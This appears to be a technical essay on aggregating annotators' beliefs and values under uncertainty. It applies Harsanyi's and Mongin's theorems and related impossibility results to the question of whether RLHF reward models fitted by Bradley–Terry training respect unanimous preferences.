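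Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Each would then prefer a certain well-being of 36, which has a utility of 6, to an even chance of 100 or 0, which has an expected utility of 5. Now compare two outcomes. In the first, one person has a well-being of 100 and another has 0. In the second, both have 36. Total well-being is higher in the first (100 against 72), so a utilitarian would choose it. The sum of utilities is higher in the second (12 against 10), so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks the second higher, as would someone who gives priority to the worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Sen's verdict that Harsanyi's theorem is "primarily a representation theorem".

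Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that this objection depends on a scale of well-being that nobody had, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Before decision theory, utilitarians could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but they hadn't settled what it would mean for one improvement to be twice as large as another. The figures of 100 and 36 in the example presuppose an answer. On this view, Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning for a vague word, rather than confusing two quantities, and then examined whether utilitarianism in that sense was true.

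Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, finds a similar defence of Harsanyi by John Broome and Mathias Risse normatively inadequate, although he grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. Greaves's reply seems strongest against the charge of confusion, but it is less helpful for deciding whether attitudes to risk should affect how much a person's gains count.

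Reward models add a complication that neither side discusses. The scale of a Bradley–Terry score comes from how consistently annotators choose. If two annotators have the same preferences over gambles but one clicks carelessly, that annotator's fitted scores have smaller gaps, so adding the two annotators' scores gives the careless one less weight. The sum has the form of Harsanyi's formula, but its weights reflect attentiveness.

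### What alignment researchers have made of the theorem

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that alignment researchers have appealed to Harsanyi's theorem to justify aggregating people's preferences. The paper rejects that aim in favour of norms that the affected parties could agree on. One example of the appeal is the LessWrong post, which argues that an AI that maximises anything other than a weighted sum could make a choice that is worse for every person. An AI with a separate term for equality, for instance, might override a unanimous preference.

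That argument requires everyone to share the same probabilities. When a reader of the post pointed to the economic literature on differing beliefs, the post's author replied that a capable AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone else. The Pareto condition could then refer to what people would want if they knew the AI's probabilities. Pitis, who uses the theorem to combine several objectives in reinforcement learning, similarly argues that the designer can impose one probability distribution on everyone, which produces "ideal" preferences that may differ from the ones people express.

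This position is coherent, but it replaces ex ante Pareto with a different condition. In the bypass example, any common probability of growth would change at least one annotator's label, so the annotators would no longer agree and the aggregate would have no agreement to respect.

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) instead keeps each person's own beliefs. It considers a machine that serves two people with different prior beliefs and makes a series of decisions as it observes the world. Both people would consider it suboptimal for the machine to maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Each would prefer it to give more weight over time to whoever predicted its observations better, because each expects to be that person.

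### Two annotators with different beliefs

Suppose now that the aggregate maximises expected utility with a belief $p_0$ and a utility function $u_0$ of its own, and that two annotators' beliefs may differ. Pick any outcome $z$ and set everyone's utility to 0 there. This changes no preferences, and it makes the constant $b$ zero. Then consider an act that leads to outcome $x$ in state $s$ and to $z$ in every other state. The weighted sum gives, for every state and every outcome,

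$$p_0(s)\,u_0(x) = a_1\,p_1(s)\,u_1(x) + a_2\,p_2(s)\,u_2(x).$$

Adding these equations over all states removes the probabilities, since each person's probabilities sum to 1, and leaves $u_0(x) = a_1 u_1(x) + a_2 u_2(x)$. Substituting this for $u_0$ on the left-hand side gives

$$a_1\big[p_0(s) - p_1(s)\big]\,u_1(x) + a_2\big[p_0(s) - p_2(s)\big]\,u_2(x) = 0.$$

Fix a state and let $x$ vary. If neither utility function is a multiple of the other, the sum can be zero for every outcome only if both coefficients are zero. So either $a_1 = 0$ or the aggregate has annotator 1's belief, and either $a_2 = 0$ or it has annotator 2's. If the two beliefs differ, it cannot have both, and one weight must be zero. The aggregate then copies the other annotator's beliefs and values. (Under Pareto indifference alone, it could also copy the annotator's beliefs and reverse their values.)

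The example of Anna and Dev shows the problem that arises if both keep a positive weight. Anna gives a strain probability 0.9 and Dev gives it 0.5, while Anna values missing the race at 0.7 and Dev at 0.3. With equal weights, the right-hand side of the first equation weights Anna's values relative to Dev's by 0.9 to 0.5 in the strain state and by 0.1 to 0.5 in the fracture state. On a scale where running the race is worth 1 and breaking the bone 0, missing the race is therefore worth 0.56 in the strain state and 0.37 in the fracture state. No single function $u_0$ can assign both values to the same outcome. An aggregate whose utilities may vary with the state can avoid this problem.

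The proof allows a compromise when values coincide. Anna and Ben both value missing the race at 0.7, but Anna gives a strain a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.5. If Anna's weight is $a$ and Ben's is $1-a$, the equations hold when the aggregate keeps their shared values and gives a strain a probability of $0.9a + 0.5(1-a)$. Statisticians call this kind of averaging *linear pooling*. If two annotators' values are exact opposites, the equations can also have solutions with two positive weights, but these are odd because the aggregate takes one annotator's values and moves that annotator's belief further from the other's.

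### More than two annotators

Mongin motivates the general problem with the example of an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit the experts' probabilities, so it asks them to rank possible versions of the policy and then combines the rankings. A developer who collects annotators' comparisons of responses is in much the same position.

For $n$ annotators, the same steps lead to

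$$\sum_i a_i\big[p_0(s) - p_i(s)\big]\,u_i(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } x.$$

The consequences depend on how varied the annotators' values and beliefs are. Their values are *independent* if, for each annotator, there are two outcomes, or mixtures of outcomes, between which only that annotator has a preference. Their beliefs are independent if no annotator's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', even with negative weights allowed. This requires at least as many states as annotators.

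Suppose values are independent. The equation must hold for the pair that only annotator $i$ cares about, where every term except $i$'s cancels, so either $a_i = 0$ or $p_i = p_0$. Everyone with nonzero weight must therefore share the aggregate's belief. Mongin calls such a person a probability dictator, but the name can mislead because several people may hold that belief. The aggregate can add up the values of everyone who shares its belief, but it must give zero weight to the values of everyone else.

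Suppose instead that the annotators' beliefs are linearly independent. For any outcome $x$ with $u_0(x) \neq 0$, dividing the state-by-state equation by $u_0(x)$ expresses $p_0$ as a combination of their beliefs, in which $p_i$ has the coefficient $a_i u_i(x)/u_0(x)$. Linearly independent beliefs can combine into $p_0$ in only one way, so this coefficient is the same for every such outcome. Annotator $i$'s values are therefore a multiple of the aggregate's unless $a_i = 0$. The aggregate can pool the beliefs of annotators who share its values, but it must give everyone else zero weight.

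| What is independent | Under weak Pareto | Under strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' values | The aggregate copies someone's beliefs | Possible only if all beliefs are identical |
| Annotators' beliefs | The aggregate copies someone's values | Possible only if all values coincide up to scale |
| Both | The aggregate copies one person's beliefs and values | Impossible |

Strong Pareto strengthens the impossibility result because it requires every person's weight to be positive. It rules out even dictatorship, since a dictator may be indifferent between two options when someone else prefers one of them.

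The impossibility under strong Pareto can also be explained without algebra. Suppose only annotator 1 cares whether the town library opens on Sundays, and only annotator 2 cares whether the swimming pool is heated. One plan opens the library on Sundays if the bypass brings growth, and another opens it if the bypass leaves the town quiet. Annotator 1 thinks growth is more likely than quiet and so prefers the first plan. Everyone else is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires the aggregate to prefer it too, which makes sense only if the aggregate assigns growth a higher probability than quiet. Now suppose there are two similar plans for heating the pool. Annotator 2 thinks quiet is more likely, so strong Pareto requires the aggregate to prefer the plan that heats the pool if the town stays quiet, but no single probability of growth is consistent with both preferences.

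With three or more annotators, compromises are possible if independence fails. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 both give growth a probability of 0.8 but have different values, while annotator 3 gives it 0.4 and has values equal to the sum of theirs, $u_3 = u_1 + u_2$. With equal weights, the equation holds for $p_0 = 0.6$ and $u_0 = 2(u_1 + u_2)$. Every weight is positive, so even strong Pareto holds. By Harsanyi's theorem, the first two annotators can be combined into one person with annotator 3's values, and linear pooling then averages that person's probability with annotator 3's. The compromise is fragile because it depends on an exact relation between the three annotators' values.

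### Other versions of the impossibility

Before Mongin, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) found a conflict of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They studied procedures that must work for any group, and assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only on their values, and that it adopts any belief they all share. They proved that if such a procedure also guarantees Pareto optimality, it must take the group's beliefs from a dictator. Their assumptions fit a developer who builds one model of annotators' forecasts and another of their values, and then combines the two.

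Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish obtained the two-person result in 1989, in a framework like Anscombe and Aumann's, where outcomes can themselves be lotteries. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993, published in 1995) extended it to any number of people and moved it to Savage's framework, where the weighted sum is obtained by dividing events finely, without assuming lotteries. Unlike Hylland and Zeckhauser, Mongin considers a single group with fixed preferences. He makes no assumption about how the aggregate would respond to a different group, or about whether it treats beliefs and values separately. Because he assumes less about the procedure, the result is harder to avoid by redesigning it, but he also needs the independence conditions.

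*Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2006) shows that two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, each conflict with strong Pareto on their own, so the conflict arises even if the aggregate is not required to maximise expected utility. P3 requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same whatever event occurs. An aggregate that averages the annotators' expected utilities violates it in the bypass example, because it ranks growth above the repair in the growth state and below the repair in the quiet state. P4 requires that a preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the prize. The library and swimming pool example violates it.

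Zuber weakens the requirement differently, by letting individuals and society depart from expected utility when probabilities are unknown, as people do when they avoid bets with unclear odds. He keeps a complete ranking, the strict form of statewise dominance, and expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities. If values are independent, strong Pareto is then possible only when everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs. Letting annotators or the aggregate be cautious about unknown odds adds an obstacle in this setting, because strong Pareto rules out such caution even when people have identical beliefs.

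More recent work drops the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. Suppose each annotator holds a range of probabilities and prefers one act to another only if it does better at every probability in that range. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that, with independent values, the aggregate's range must lie inside the range of each annotator who has positive weight. If annotator 1's probability of growth runs from 0.6 to 0.9 and annotator 2's from 0.4 to 0.7, an aggregate with a range from 0.6 to 0.7 can give weight to both. If their ranges don't overlap, at least one of them must have zero weight.

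Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, first circulated in 2025, finds that this room for compromise shrinks when beliefs come in degrees of plausibility. In his model, each person assigns every probability distribution $p$ a number $c(p)$, which is 0 for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. The person ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$ if, for every $p$,

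$$\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(f(s)\big) + c(p) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s)\,u\big(g(s)\big).$$

An implausible distribution has a large $c(p)$, so it can block the preference only if $g$ does much better under it. Nakamura proves that, with independent values, the aggregate must give someone zero weight unless there is a distribution that everybody considers most plausible. If one annotator's most plausible probability of growth is 0.65 and another's is 0.66, someone gets zero weight, even if each considers the other's figure almost as plausible. The model is unusual in allowing intransitive preferences, and Nakamura concedes that using them for social evaluation is controversial. Still, the result suggests that allowing vague beliefs does less to avoid the impossibility than one might hope.

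Changing the kind of agreement that counts may not help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers a mirror image of the Pareto principle, which says that society should not judge one option to be at least as good as another if nobody does. This principle also leads to a severe impossibility.

### Do large pools ever agree?

A practical objection is that Pareto conditions apply only when people agree, and large groups of annotators are almost never unanimous. The conditions may therefore place no real constraint on a reward model trained on data from thousands of people. If even one annotator's preferences exactly reverse another's, weak Pareto never applies.

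Mongin shows formally that unanimous preferences must exist if annotators' values are independent. Each of the $n$ annotators has a pair of options that only they care about. One lottery gives each of the better options with probability $1/n$, and a second does the same for the worse options. Every annotator prefers the first lottery. For the two annotators in the bypass example, this construction compares the repair with an even chance of growth or quiet, and both prefer the repair, by 0.6 to 0.5.

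The answer is correct but matters little in practice. With 1,000 annotators, each person's stake in the comparison is a thousandth of their stake in their own pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their choices would be close to random, so their agreement would be hard to detect in any dataset.

The library example gives a better answer, because strong Pareto also applies when the people who care agree and the rest are indifferent. Adding 1,000 annotators who use neither the library nor the pool therefore changes nothing. Two people with private concerns and different beliefs are enough to make strong Pareto impossible, however many annotators there are. Zuber similarly observes that the impossibility still holds if only some individuals have independent values. Exact indifference is an idealisation, but many questions put to a chatbot matter to only a few people.

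As the pool of annotators grows, however, independence eventually has to fail. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* notes that if individual preferences are varied enough, any expected utility ranking is a weighted combination of them. Pareto indifference then rules out none of these rankings. With $k$ states and $m$ outcomes, this can happen once there are $k(m-1)$ annotators. In the bypass example, which has two states and three outcomes, four annotators can be enough. But ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 states, and with 50 outcomes the threshold is 50,176 annotators. For advice that depends on many facts, even a large pool may be well below the threshold.

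A more varied pool can remove the conflict in the bypass example. Add annotator 3, who wants growth but gives it a probability of 0.1, and annotator 4, who wants quiet but gives growth a probability of 0.9. Both expect a utility of only 0.1 from the bypass and prefer the repair, so the annotators no longer all agree. The average of the four expected utilities is now 0.5 for the bypass and 0.6 for the repair. An aggregate with the average belief and the average values gives the same scores.

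This follows more generally from the state-by-state equation. With equal weights, the right-hand side is the average across annotators of $p_i(s)\,u_i(x)$. An average of products equals the product of the averages when the two quantities are uncorrelated. So if annotators' beliefs are uncorrelated with their values, for every state and outcome, the average of their expected utilities is itself an expected utility, and equal weights satisfy both ex ante and ex post Pareto. The important question in a large pool is therefore whether annotators with different values also have different beliefs. In the original bypass example, the correlation was perfect because each annotator expected the effect they wanted.

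## Whether one score per response avoids the impossibility

When annotators' beliefs and values are correlated, as in the bypass example, a weighted sum of their expected utilities is generally not itself an expected utility. But a reward model needs only one number for each response, so a developer could use the sum without looking for a group belief behind it. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* finds that this approach works mathematically but has a drawback. Whether ordinary training produces such a sum is a separate question.

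### A weighted sum with no belief behind it

Mongin drops the requirement that the aggregate value an outcome in the same way in every state. Economists sometimes allow this for individuals too, because a fortune is worth less to someone in the states where they die tomorrow. They call it *state-dependent utility*. The aggregate then has a separate utility function $w_s$ for each state:

$$V_0(f) = \sum_s w_s\big(f(s)\big), \qquad w_s(x) = \sum_i a_i\, p_i(s)\, u_i(x).$$

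This is the weighted sum of the annotators' expected utilities, grouped by state, so it satisfies strong Pareto if the weights are positive, no matter how much the annotators disagree.

A response-level reward can take this form, as a short derivation shows. Let $U_i(y)$ be annotator $i$'s expected utility if someone follows response $y$ to a given prompt, and set $r(y) = \sum_i a_i U_i(y)$. A policy $\pi$ then has the expected reward

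$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) = \sum_i a_i \Big[\sum_y \pi(y)\, U_i(y)\Big].$$

Each bracket is one annotator's expected utility from the policy. If every annotator prefers $\pi$ to $\pi'$, every bracket is larger for $\pi$, so $\pi$ has the higher expected reward. Ex ante Pareto therefore holds for single responses and for policies that sample among them.

The price is that the scores no longer contain a group belief. Take Anna and Dev, who disagree about both the runner's shin and the value of missing the race. With equal weights, the formula gives these values of $w_s$:

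| State | Running the race | Missing the race | Breaking the bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Fracture | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0 |

Light training scores 0.70, because the runner races if the injury is a strain and breaks the bone otherwise. Rest scores $0.39 + 0.11 = 0.50$. The first column could be read as a 70 per cent probability of a strain, but the second splits in the ratio 0.39 to 0.11, which would suggest 78 per cent. A probability of 50 per cent also fits, if running the race is worth 1.4 in the strain state and 0.6 in the fracture state. All these readings give the same scores, so we couldn't identify the aggregate's belief by comparing acts.

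The developer loses any estimate of how likely a strain is, and also cannot replace the annotators' forecasts with better medical information while keeping their values, because each entry in the table combines the two. In the bypass example, the aggregate still violates statewise dominance. This inconsistency can go unnoticed when a reward model scores only responses, because detecting it requires scores for outcomes as well.

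Mongin is unimpressed by the escape because, he writes, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox" if we place no restriction on which probabilities the aggregate might hold. He then tests a middle position due to Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, who allow state-dependent utility but identify beliefs by also asking what a person would prefer if the probabilities took specified values.

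Suppose we also require Pareto for the preferences that Anna, Dev and the aggregate would have if a strain had a probability of one half. By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate must then combine Anna's and Dev's values with the same relative weights in both states. But its actual preferences give Anna's values more relative weight in the strain state than in the fracture state. No choice of belief for the aggregate can remove this difference, because a belief multiplies both annotators' weights in a state by the same factor. Changing the $a_i$ does not remove it either.

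Mongin's general result is that one annotator must again dictate the aggregate's relative probabilities in the states where annotators' values are independent. Values might be independent in some states and not in others. For example, in good weather one holidaymaker may love climbing and another swimming, while in bad weather neither cares which they do. We therefore avoid the impossibility completely only if we don't try to say what the aggregate believes.

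### What unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting produces

To compute the weighted sum, a developer would need each annotator's expected utilities on a numerical scale, but ordinary training uses labels that record which response the annotator preferred. To see what scores training on these labels produces, first suppose that the reward model can give every response any score, and that the data contain the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair.

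Let $D(z)$ be the probability of drawing response $z$ for a comparison, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labels that favour $y$ over $z$. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of what Bradley–Terry fitting does here. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

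The right-hand side is the *Borda score* of $y$, its average share of wins against a randomly drawn response. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so the reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. The identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking chess players.

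Borda scores respect unanimous preferences between single responses. If an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, they will pick $y$ over any third response at least as often as they pick $y'$ over it. They also pick $y$ more often when the two meet directly. If this is true of every annotator, $y$ has the higher Borda score and so the higher reward. (If the labels contain no noise, the best-fitting gap may be infinite, but it still has the right sign.)

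The assumption of full comparison data matters because, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, usually no more than one person labels each comparison in practice. Suppose half the annotators rank four responses in the order $y, y', z_1, z_2$ and the other half rank them $z_1, z_2, y, y'$. Everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$. But if one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, there is a 1 in 16 chance that $y$ loses to both $z_1$ and $z_2$ while $y'$ beats both. Then $y$ has one win and $y'$ has two, so $y'$ gets the higher reward even though it lost to $y$. With many labels for each pair, this reversal becomes very unlikely.

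Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues show that the fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. This rule also respects unanimity between single responses, because if everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, then $y$ beats $y'$ and every response that $y'$ beats.

### Unanimous preferences about mixtures

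Borda scores and weighted sums of utilities can rank mixtures of responses differently. In one example, two annotators label three new responses, A, B and C, without noise.

| | A | B | C | Coin flip between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's expected utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 2's expected utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Borda score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

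The annotators rank the responses in opposite orders, so their preferences split evenly on every pair and all three rewards are equal. The reward model therefore scores B the same as a coin flip between A and C, although both annotators clearly prefer B, which violates weak Pareto. A weighted sum with equal weights would give B a score of 0.9 and A and C 0.5 each.

This failure can carry over to the trained policy. If the base model produces A, B and C equally often, equal rewards provide no training signal to change those frequencies. The trained policy then gives each annotator an expected utility of about 0.63, whereas always answering B would give both of them 0.9.

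Fitting the same labels differently would not solve the problem. Suppose B were worth 0.1 to each annotator instead of 0.9. Their rankings, and so their labels, would be the same, but both would prefer the coin flip to B. Any procedure that uses only these labels must give the same result in both cases, so it violates weak Pareto in at least one of them.

Noise in the annotators' choices helps because they make more mistakes when two responses are close in value. If we use the table's expected utilities as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, annotator 1 picks A over B about 52 per cent of the time and annotator 2 about 29 per cent. The fitted reward is then 0.38 higher for B than for A, close to the average utility gap of 0.4.

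This no longer holds when annotators are more decisive. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 raises the average gap to 4, but the fitted gap rises only to 0.55. Multiplying them by 50 raises the average gap to 20, and the fitted gap falls to about 0.01. The logistic function flattens out, so a strong preference affects the fit little more than a moderate one does. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that win rates cannot identify average utility unless the function relating utility gaps to choices is linear. They also report a worst-case result by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, in which the loss of average utility from choosing the Borda winner grows at least in proportion to annotators' decisiveness.

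Borda scores also depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose we add a response A′ that is nearly identical to A but that both annotators consider slightly worse. With noiseless labels and equal sampling, A wins every comparison with A′ and still splits its comparisons with B and C. Its reward rises above those of B and C, which remain equal to each other. The reward model therefore scores the coin flip between A and C above B, although both annotators prefer B, whereas without A′ it scored the two equally.

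Language models often produce such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, so adding a near-copy changes the rewards very little. In the example, this would bring the scores of A, B and C back towards equality, but information about how much the annotators like B would still be missing.

Developers could collect that information by asking annotators to compare B with the coin flip directly. Other work discussed by Halpern and colleagues suggests that two comparisons per annotator can sometimes be enough to recover how different types of annotator are distributed in the population. That result depends on structural assumptions about utilities, and developers must track which labels came from the same person.

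### When responses share parameters

Real reward models compute scores for all responses with the same parameters. This lets them score text that no annotator has seen, but it means they can't set each response's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that sharing parameters can break even the guarantee for single responses. They study *linear* rewards, in which a pretrained language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusts only the weights.

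We can read the two features in their counterexample as detail and accuracy. The three responses have features $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. Two-thirds of annotators like detail but care far more about accuracy. The rest dislike detail and are indifferent to accuracy. The majority ranks $a$ first, then $b$, then $c$, and the minority ranks them in reverse.

Suppose the data also include a near-copy of each response. The copy $c'$ is slightly less detailed than $c$ and very slightly more accurate. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, the majority for its accuracy and the minority for its brevity. But almost all the other comparisons are disputed, and these disputed comparisons determine the fit. With logistic loss, the best-fitting scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ approach 0.94, 0.47 and 0 as the copies approach the originals. The only linear reward with those scores gives 0.47 for each unit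 of detail and nothing for accuracy, so it ranks the less detailed $c'$ below $c$.

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure extends to a wide class of convex losses, including the one used in Bradley–Terry training. One parameter value in their proof is wrong, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that correcting it does not change the result. Ge and colleagues also show that replacing individual labels with majority votes does not help, because any rule that uses only majority preferences and must return a linear reward fails on some data.

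In the example, the set of linear rewards does contain a good answer. Each annotator's preferences come from a linear reward, and the sum of those rewards is also linear and ranks $c'$ above $c$. This sum is the state-dependent aggregate from Mongin's possibility result. Training could have produced it, but produced a different reward because the loss is lower for rewards that fit the disputed comparisons well overall.

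Ge and colleagues propose a fix that builds the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining responses in order of Copeland score and picks the first one that a linear reward can place there without reversing any unanimous preference. This satisfies Pareto for the responses in the data if linear rewards can represent each annotator's ranking. However, the number of optimisation problems to solve can grow with the square of the number of responses.

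### Whether larger models help

Using a more flexible reward model does not guarantee that it will respect unanimous preferences. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct, for polynomials of any fixed degree, a dataset on which the best-fitting reward reverses a unanimous preference. They do the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable upper limit. Two features and three annotators are enough in both cases. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in language models.

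They explain that disputed comparisons limit how large the parameters can grow in training, because these comparisons penalise large score gaps in either direction. Within that limit, comparisons whose embedding differences are large or point in a common direction have the most influence on the parameters. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has little effect on the loss, so the model may get it wrong in order to fit the others.

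A fitted reward can misrank a pair of responses even without disagreement between annotators, if something else constrains the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with one annotator, three responses and a linear reward of fixed length. Two of the comparisons are between responses with widely separated embeddings, and they pull the reward towards one feature. The third is between responses with similar embeddings and depends mainly on the other feature, and the fitted reward ranks that pair incorrectly.

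Every model of a fixed size fails on some dataset. But for any given finite set of responses with distinct embeddings, a large enough network can give each response its own score, and the Borda result then applies again. Even a linear reward can do this when the number of responses exceeds the number of features by at most one, unless the embeddings are specially arranged. Large reward models usually adjust the embedding during training, so they have more freedom than the linear case suggests. They also have to score far more text than they were trained on, and a perfect fit to the training data guarantees nothing about their scores on new text.

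Nasipuri and colleagues estimated how often reversals happen, using data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They fitted linear rewards to samples of 500 topics, using an embedding with 768 features. On average, Bradley–Terry fitting reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous pairs, and their own method reversed 0.44 per cent. Their method adds a correction to each response's linear score, requires the corrected scores to respect every unanimous pair, and searches for a linear part that needs small corrections and misorders few pairs.

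Only the linear part can score new responses, since nobody has calculated corrections for them. The percentages are for that part, evaluated on the preferences used for fitting. Reversals therefore also occur outside contrived examples, though they were fairly rare in these data. The percentages don't measure how often reversals occur in reward models that also train the embedding, or for responses outside the sample.

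Richer embeddings can also expose cycles in the pooled preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and *agreement cost*, which comes from pooled preferences that no set of scores can fit. Suppose two-thirds of labels favour $y_1$ over $y_2$, two-thirds favour $y_2$ over $y_3$, and two-thirds favour $y_3$ over $y_1$. Score gaps around this cycle must add up to zero, but a perfect fit would need each gap to be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The cycle appears only if the embedding separates all three responses rather than merging two of them.

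In experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues found that embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the embedding gained dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. In their setting, however, the lowest achievable total cannot rise as dimensions are added, because a model with the finer embedding can reproduce any reward based on the coarser one. Where the measured total did rise, the likely cause is the fitting procedure or the way the researchers estimated the loss.

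Agreement cost also doesn't measure Pareto violations. Annotators aren't unanimous about any pair in the cycle, so any scores for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ satisfy Pareto for single responses. A weighted sum of expected utilities would also fit the cyclic win rates badly, but it would still respect every unanimous preference. A developer who chooses an embedding only to predict pooled labels well has a different goal from satisfying Pareto.

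### Data that restore the weighted sum

Hollender and Kraiczy also have a positive result about the data instead of the model. Suppose annotator $i$'s expected utility is linear in the embedding, with weights $v_i$. The annotator's choice between two responses then depends only on the direction from one embedding to the other. Suppose also that the training comparisons cover all directions uniformly and that the distance between the two embeddings is the same in every comparison. A linear reward fitted with Bradley–Terry loss then satisfies Pareto if the vectors $v_i$ of at least two annotators point in different directions.

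The version of Pareto they prove is stronger than one about the responses in a dataset. If $\theta$ is the fitted reward's list of weights, then for every direction $d$ in the embedding space,

$$\text{if } v_i \cdot d > 0 \text{ for every annotator } i, \text{ then } \theta \cdot d > 0.$$

This condition links their theorem to Mongin's. If there is a direction that every annotator likes, Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, implies that $\theta = \sum_i a_i v_i$ for some non-negative weights $a_i$ that are not all zero. The fitted reward is then a weighted sum of the annotators' expected utilities. It also respects unanimous preferences between mixtures, because the expected score of a mixture depends only on its average embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy don't state this last step, but it follows from their theorem.

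The result is consistent with the example of A, B and C, where noiseless labels could not reveal whether the annotators preferred B to a coin flip. The labels in that example gave only each annotator's ranking of three responses. The result instead relies on comparisons in every direction, which show exactly where each annotator's preference switches. With linear utilities, those switching points reveal how the annotator trades one feature against another.

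Hollender and Kraiczy show that even when directions are uniform, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate Pareto if comparisons in some directions involve larger distances than others. Developers can correct for distance by rescaling each difference between embeddings before calculating the loss. Responses sampled from a language model tend to differ in a few common ways, which makes the directions uneven. This is harder to fix, and developers may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

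Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each acting as a voter, and they consider unanimity more realistic among these than among many human raters. With human annotators, each $v_i$ reflects what a person expects as well as what they want. If both annotators' directions in the bypass example score the bypass above the repair, a reward that meets the Pareto condition must do so too, even though each annotator is counting on an effect that the other thinks unlikely.

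## Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin called agreement like that in the bypass example *spurious unanimity*, in which people share a preference but not the reasons for it. Unanimity is *genuine* when they share the reasons too. He wrote *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* in 1997 for a conference, and it influenced other economists for nearly two decades before a journal published it in 2016. According to Baccelli and Pivato, Mongin saw spurious unanimity as the source of his own impossibility theorem.

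### Three premises and a bridge

Mongin's argument concerns a social observer, someone who ranks options on behalf of everyone. In preference learning this is the developer who decides what a reward model should score highly. Mongin assumes that individuals are rational and can state their reasons, so the problem does not come from anyone's confusion. He relies on three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
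2. People's preferences between the options are not, by themselves, such a reason.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them.

Together these mean that only people's reasons can support the ranking. If the reasons conflict, the observer needs a principle for deciding between them, and the third premise forbids adding one. So the agreement does not bind the observer. It does not commit them to the opposite ranking either, because on Mongin's account their deliberation has no determinate result. The annotators' agreement therefore doesn't oblige the council to choose the bypass, but the argument doesn't show that the council should choose the repair.

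Mongin illustrates agreement for opposite reasons with two countries separated by a river. L is poor, with old crafts, fairly clean farming and a peaceful society. T has grown rich quickly but has damaged its traditions and its environment in the process. An international organisation will pay for a bridge as soon as the people of L agree. One group in L wants the old way of life to disappear and expects products, people and techniques from T to flood in. The other group values the old way of life and expects T's businesses to ignore L because it is so small, so that the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Both groups therefore want the bridge, but Mongin holds that the organisation should not use their agreement to justify paying for it.

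### How to construct such cases

The general version needs an event $E$ and two outcomes, $c$ and $c'$. Act $a$ leads to $c$ if $E$ happens and to $c'$ if it does not. Act $b$ does the reverse. Write $E^c$ for the event that $E$ does not happen. Collecting terms in the expected utilities gives

$$U_i(a) - U_i(b) = \big[p_i(E) - p_i(E^c)\big]\,\big[u_i(c) - u_i(c')\big].$$

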